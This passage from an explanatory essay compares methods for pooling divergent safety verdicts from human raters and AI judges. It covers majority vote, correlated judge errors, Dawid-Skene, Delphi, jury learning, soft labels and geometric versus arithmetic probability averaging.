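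Replacing many human raters with a single judge also removes a partial protection, which is that strict and lenient raters largely cancel out. Suppose 100 raters each label 100 borderline outputs, which a rater of average strictness would flag half the time. If the raters' strictness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the overall share flagged will usually be between 46% and 54%. If one judge with a strictness drawn from the same curve labels all 10,000 outputs, the share could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Labelling more outputs won't reduce this error, even if the judge's verdicts are perfectly consistent.

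Using several AI judges helps only if their biases differ. All nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study flagged comments targeting Muslims more readily than their general strictness would predict. In *aipsy-judge*, all three judges tended to rate warm but empty replies as empathetic, including some that the psychologist scored very low.

*aipsy-judge* tried to correct such problems by training a judge that anyone can run without depending on a company's updates. Its developers combined the three judges' scores, giving more weight to whichever seemed most trustworthy on each measure, and trained an open model to reproduce the result. They used the psychologist's ratings as a guide, but decided that the psychologist was too lenient about medical advice and about chatbots encouraging dependence, so they deliberately made the target stricter on those two measures. That may be sensible for a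 tool that screens conversations for danger, but anyone who uses the judge also adopts its developers' view of how cautious to be.

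## How should divergent verdicts be pooled?

When several evaluators judge the same output, someone has to combine their verdicts into one decision. Pooling can cancel out individual mistakes, but the pooling rule also affects how readily the panel flags an output. Two developers could therefore collect the same labels and publish very different safety records by using different rules.

### Strict and lenient pooling rules

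Suppose three evaluators judge independently, and each catches 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the developer flags whatever at least two of them flag, the panel catches 65% of harmful outputs (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4) and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If one flag is enough, it catches 94% (1 − 0.4³) and wrongly flags 27%. Here are the expected results for 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful:

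| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is nine times as bad | Cost if both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 40.0 | 90.0 | 450.0 | 130.0 |
| Any one flags | 6.4 | 243.9 | 301.5 | 250.3 |
| Majority vote | 35.2 | 25.2 | 342.0 | 60.4 |
| All three flag | 78.4 | 0.9 | 706.5 | 79.3 |

With this mix of outputs, flagging an output whenever any one evaluator flags it does less harm overall than majority vote if a miss is more than about 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who uses majority vote because it seems neutral is acting as if misses were less serious than that.

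Majority vote and "any one flags" both tell harmful outputs from harmless ones better than a single evaluator does (a signal detection *d′* of 2.3 and 2.1, compared with 1.5). But majority vote is more lenient than a single evaluator (a criterion of +0.77, compared with +0.51), while "any one flags" is much stricter (−0.46). The choice of rule can therefore matter more than whether the panel members are slightly anxious or slightly relaxed.

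### When evaluators share a blind spot

These figures hold only if evaluators make their mistakes independently, but people with similar temperaments may miss the same outputs. For example, if all three evaluators are alert to threats but relaxed about health, each might catch 90% of threats but only 30% of bad medical advice. If the harmful outputs are split evenly between the two, each evaluator still catches 60% overall, but a majority catches only 59%, slightly less than one evaluator alone. "Any one flags" catches 83% instead of 94%.

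Evaluators may also share false alarms. Suppose half of the harmless outputs mention violence, and each of three evaluators wrongly flags 18% of those and 2% of the rest. A majority vote then wrongly flags 4% of harmless outputs, compared with 3% if each evaluator wrongly flagged 10% of both kinds. If one flag is enough, 25% are wrongly flagged instead of 27%, because the false alarms tend to fall on the same outputs.

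A common way to measure this overlap is the effective number of votes:

Effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of evaluators and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For the harmful outputs in this example, *ρ* is 0.375, so three evaluators provide about 1.7 effective votes. Even a thousand evaluators with that correlation would provide fewer than 2.7.

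Researchers have mostly applied this formula to AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges provided 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

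AI judges' errors are also correlated on safety data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of responses from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.37 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Using models from three different companies therefore did little to make the errors independent.

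However, an "error" here means disagreement with the dataset's label. If a label is wrong and all three judges see that, the calculation counts their answers as a shared mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation for ten weaker judges on another dataset. But stronger judges make few errors, so wrong labels could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

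A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge, despite providing about 2.6 effective votes. By contrast, Kohli's panel was no better than its best member. A developer can't rely on a panel to beat its best judge, and may not know which judge is best without trusted labels.

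### Majority votes, means and medians

In a majority vote, the developer gives all raters equal weight and takes the more common verdict. This works well if raters are better than chance, make independent mistakes and are answering the same question. It fails if most of them share a mistake, or if the minority has noticed a harm that the majority doesn't recognise.

Developers often pool numerical scores by taking the mean or the median. The mean uses every score, but one unusual judge can move it enough to hide a failure. In *aipsy-judge*, Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to the poor reply to a user in immediate danger of self-harm. If the other two judges had each given 1, the mean would be 2.3 and the median 1. *aipsy-judge* argues against equal-weight averaging for this reason. Its developers have an interest in this conclusion because they offer their own judge as the alternative, but that doesn't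 affect the arithmetic.

It is harder for one judge to move the median than the mean. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used the median of five AI judges' scores to rate 2,849 answers to medical questions. Each judge scored seven kinds of harm from 0 to 1, and the system marked an answer as critical if the median for any kind of harm reached 0.4. It marked 13.4% of answers to one set of exam questions as critical, compared with 2.9% of answers about research abstracts.

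The strictest judge, Gemma 3, gave an average harm score of 0.158, more than twice the 0.072 given by the most lenient, Ministral. Yet their scores correlated more strongly than those of any other pair (0.53), so much of their disagreement was about how high to score. Taking the median limits the influence of the strictest and most lenient judges.

The median also limits the influence of outlying judges who are right. If five judges score an answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.3 and the answer passes, although two judges consider it very harmful. The mean, 0.46, would mark it as critical. Ministral, one of the judges, had also written all the answers, and its score matched the median 71% of the time. The study compared the judges with each other rather than with clinicians, so it shows that the median resists outliers but doesn't show whether its verdicts are correct.

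A stricter rule than majority vote may help if the whole panel is too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of the last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. In a sample of 50 replies, four AI judges found that 66% to 84% handled the missing information appropriately, while two independent clinicians found that 52% and 70% did. In an exploratory analysis, passing a reply only if all the judges approved looked better than majority vote.

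That is the same as the "any one flags" rule. It may have worked because its strictness offset the judges' leniency. If so, it would make a strict panel worse. The sample was also small, and the author was one of the three people whose majority verdict served as a reference. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies the same rule to database code, accepting it only when every judge approves. Code is better for testing such rules because researchers can run it to see whether the judges were right.

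### Estimating each rater's error rates

The Dawid-Skene method (1979) weights verdicts by each rater's estimated error rates, without needing known answers. It starts with a provisional label for each output, usually the majority vote. It uses these labels to estimate how often each rater flags harmful outputs and how often they flag harmless ones. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

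Suppose one in ten outputs is harmful. The method estimates that a strict rater flags 90% of harmful outputs and 30% of harmless ones, while a lenient rater flags 50% and 2%. It would combine their verdicts like this:

| Strict rater | Lenient rater | Probability that the output is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 89% |
| Passes | Flags | 28% |
| Flags | Passes | 15% |
| Passes | Passes | 0.8% |

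A flag from the lenient rater counts for more because that rater seldom flags harmless outputs. The developer still has to choose a threshold for blocking an output. At 10%, one flag from either rater would be enough, while at 50% both would have to flag it.

The method assumes that each output has one correct label, that raters' errors are independent given that label, and that a rater's error rates are the same for all content. All three assumptions can fail. If most raters share a blind spot, the method will treat their consensus as evidence of accuracy. If a minority group consistently recognises a harm that others miss, the method will treat the group's flags as false alarms and discount them in future. A related method, MACE, is even less suited to differences in strictness. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes MACE as assuming that a rater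 either gives the true label or produces noise, so it cannot represent a rater who competently applies a different threshold.

How well a pooling method works depends on how well the data fit its assumptions. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid-Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters were more prone to misses than to false alarms, as lenient safety raters would be. But the study used simulated, independent votes. With real AI judges, Kohli found that Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

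A simpler rule may also be more reliable when data are limited. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) used majority vote for its panel of 11 models, citing earlier studies in which majority vote outperformed Dawid-Skene with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. Dawid-Skene estimates several error rates per rater, and those estimates can reflect chance patterns rather than real differences between raters.

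### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, weights experts by how well they do on questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each question, experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. A well-calibrated expert's ranges will contain the answer about nine times in ten, and experts with poor calibration may get no weight. Experts also get more weight for narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by making their ranges wide enough.

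An organisation could use this method with auditors by asking them to predict the results of tests it has already run, such as how many difficult software tasks a model completed. If an anxious auditor consistently overestimated what models could do, the organisation would give that auditor's verdicts less weight because of the errors, not the anxiety.

The method assumes that skill on the known questions carries over to the unknown one. This is doubtful if auditors practise on software tests and then estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. The method also can't settle disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, which could remain even if two auditors predicted every test result equally well.

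### Structured discussion

In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously. An organiser summarises the answers and sends them back, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats for a few rounds. The result is often the median of the final estimates. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate, and the exchange of reasons can correct a factual mistake that a vote would leave in place.

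The Delphi method relies on experts changing their estimates because they have learned something, but they may move towards the middle only because they dislike standing out. If agreeable experts do this more than stubborn ones, temperament will influence the final estimate even though everyone seems to agree. Organisers can check for this by keeping the first-round estimates and asking anyone who changes theirs which new fact or argument persuaded them. If the group converges without any new reasons, its agreement provides little extra evidence.

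### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, a model learns to predict how individual raters would label a new output. The developer decides whose views should count by specifying the composition of a jury. The system then repeatedly draws simulated jurors to match that composition and pools their predicted verdicts.

The jury's composition can decide the result. In the conversation about "the lynching tree", 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters said the chatbot's reply was unsafe. At those rates, a jury of two Black and ten White raters would cast 42% of its votes for "unsafe" on average, and a jury with six of each would cast 53%. The developer could choose a jury to give more weight to the people an output would affect, or to get a convenient answer, so outsiders need to know how it made the choice.

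The method also depends on predicting individual judgments well. In the PluriHarms tests, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's predictions were off by an average of 20 points out of 100 when it was given a person's own past ratings, 23 when given a written summary of the person's values, and 25 when given the group's averages.

This supports modelling people from their past ratings instead of descriptions. But some of the gain may come from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores, rather than what they value. An average error of 20 points is also large enough to change many borderline verdicts. Simulated jurors may share the predicting model's mistakes, even if the people they are meant to represent are diverse.

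### Keeping the full distribution

A developer can also store how raters' answers were split instead of choosing one label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts hard labels, which give each item a single answer, with soft labels, which can record the share of raters who chose each answer. Under majority vote, an output that 51% of raters flagged gets the same hard label as one that 99% flagged. With soft labels, a developer can treat the two differently, and other people can apply their own thresholds to the same data.

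Two flags from three raters are weaker evidence than 200 from 300. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, corrected for this by adding one imaginary vote to each side, which turns two out of three into 60% but leaves 200 out of 300 at almost 67%. The correction treats raters as interchangeable, so it doesn't adjust for one who is unusually strict.

Soft labels also change how to score an AI classifier. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing the classifier with one rater at a time and averaging the scores. Suppose 90% of raters flag one output and 60% flag another, while one classifier flags only the first and a second classifier flags only the other. Both are 50% accurate against the majority verdict, but averaging over individual raters gives the first classifier 65% and the second 35%,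 because the second misses the clearer case.

Resnick and colleagues accept that this isn't always the right approach. If each output has an objectively correct label, and an obvious mistake is no worse than a subtle one, classifiers should be scored against the correct labels. They prove that if nobody has those labels, no finite panel can guarantee the right score, and a panel of three can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly.

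Keeping the distribution of verdicts preserves evaluators' mistakes and temperament along with their values. If 60% of a panel flags an item, the split could mean that the evaluators hold different moral views, that some were careless, or that 60% of them happened to be strict.

### Pooling two auditors' probabilities

Probabilities contain more information than verdicts, but there are several ways to combine them. The two auditors who started at 1% and 30% ended at 4.8% and 68.2% after seeing the same test result. The arithmetic mean of their final probabilities is 36.5%.

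The alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The two evaluators' odds are 5 to 99 and 150 to 70, or about 0.051 and 2.143. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.329, a probability of about 25%. If the organisation opposes any release with a risk above 30%, the choice of average determines whether it opposes this one.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online forum post, defends the arithmetic mean for cases where one expert is right but you don't know which. If two auditors are equally likely to be right, the overall probability is halfway between theirs. The post also notes that the arithmetic mean keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each 32.5%, so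 the total is less than 100%.

The geometric mean is consistent in a different way, in that it gives the same answer whether people pool their probabilities before or after updating on evidence. This matters when they read the same evidence but have different priors. Pooling the auditors' priors with the geometric mean gives 6.2%, which the test result raises to 25%, and pooling after the update also gives 25%. With the arithmetic mean, pooling the priors gives 15.5%, which the test result raises to 48%, but pooling after the update gives 36.5%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that geometric pooling can be interpreted as averaging the experts' evidence.

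The pooling rules differ most when someone gives a very low probability. The concerned forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. The arithmetic mean of two estimates can't fall below half the higher one, so one alarmed auditor always has substantial influence. With the geometric mean, one extremely confident optimist can pull the result close to zero, which is reasonable if the optimist has strong evidence but dangerous if they are overconfident.

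Commenters on the forum post cite forecasting data in which averaging log-odds (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds) did better than averaging probabilities. Those forecasts were about questions that people could later check, so they only indirectly support using the method on catastrophic risks. In another reply, a commenter imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and one who puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which is absurd. A commenter responded that people shouldn't simply average probabilities when they already know roughly what the true odds are.

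Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that multiplying odds is correct when experts start with the same even prior and then see independent evidence. Two such experts who each reach 80% should together reach 94%. The auditors had different priors and saw the same test, so the result doesn't apply to them. Multiplying their odds would give 9.8%, just under a 10% threshold for approving a release, while both averages would be above it.

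Tammet and colleagues also prove that for two estimates, all three methods give a result above 50% if the estimates add up to more than 100%, and below 50% if they add up to less. A test that scores only yes-or-no answers at 50% would therefore not distinguish the methods. Safety decisions often use much lower thresholds, where the choice of method matters.

### One standard or preserved disagreement?

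A dispute about what a safety label is for underlies these methods. One side wants a single standard that it can enforce. Resnick and colleagues describe platforms that treat their detailed policies as defining the correct answer. On these platforms, disagreement among raters shows that a post is hard to judge but doesn't change whether it breaks the rules. A single standard is practical because a filter must either block an output or let it through, and because users can't follow or challenge a rule that changes with the rater.

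Other researchers, however, think pooling removes information developers need. In a 2024 workshop paper, *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant reported that safety annotations contradicted each other and that existing aggregation methods did not remove the contradictions. Aggregation also erased differences between people from different combinations of social groups.

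Majority voting can produce a contradiction even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a policy bans outputs that are both dangerous and usable. One rater thinks an output is both, another thinks it is dangerous but not usable, and a third thinks it is usable but not dangerous. A majority then says the output is dangerous and a majority says it is usable, but a majority also says it doesn't break the policy. The developer must choose whether to count votes on each criterion, which would ban the output, or on the final verdict, which would allow it.

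Oesterling and colleagues suggest protecting minority views within one policy. They infer what each demographic group treats as unsafe, then add the rules particular to under-represented groups to the majority's policy. This applies "any one flags" to groups, so it reduces misses but increases false alarms. Because the method only adds rules, it doesn't help people whose dialect the majority wrongly flags as offensive.

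Supporters of a single standard can reply that preserving disagreement only postpones the decision, since someone must eventually choose a threshold or a jury. They can also say that some choices shouldn't be personal. Bomb instructions endanger other people, so a user's own tolerance for risk shouldn't determine whether a chatbot provides them.

A developer can enforce one rule and still keep a record of who disagreed with it. The developer can then see which groups the rule disadvantages and revise it without collecting all the labels again. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, which compared labels from over 100 crowd raters with experts' labels for 350 chatbot conversations, similarly proposes using the crowd's disagreement instead of treating the experts as the only source of truth.

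A single standard makes most sense for harms to third parties, while personal settings make more sense for things like crude jokes in a private chat. In either case, developers have little reason to discard the individual labels, apart from the cost of storing them and the need to protect raters' privacy.

### Matching the method to the disagreement

Before choosing a method, a developer should find out why the evaluators disagree:

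| Cause | How to recognise it | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Raters change their own answers when they see the same output again | Majority vote, mean or median, with more raters |
| Different strictness | Some raters flag more of everything but rank outputs much as others do | Correct for strictness or use Dawid-Skene, then apply a published threshold |
| Different values | Raters repeatedly disagree about certain content and give moral reasons | Keep the distribution, report groups separately or choose a jury openly |

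Disagreements caused by differences in knowledge need another approach. If one rater knows that a drug dose is lethal and four don't, the developer should check the dose rather than count votes. When the developer can't check directly, it may help to have the raters discuss the case or to weight their verdicts by past performance.

Evaluators' disagreements often have several causes at once, so a developer should account for random error and strictness before asking whether the remaining disagreements reflect values. This helps the developer avoid preserving careless mistakes as differences in values or removing sincere minority views as errors.

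A developer can also compare several pooling rules on outputs with trusted labels before using one on new data. Hossain and colleagues trained a system to choose between four rules using 100 labelled examples from each new dataset. It chose plain majority vote on all eight datasets about factual accuracy, so a more complicated rule isn't always worth using. But for safety judgments, the best-scoring rule may be the one that best matches the caution of whoever supplied the labels.
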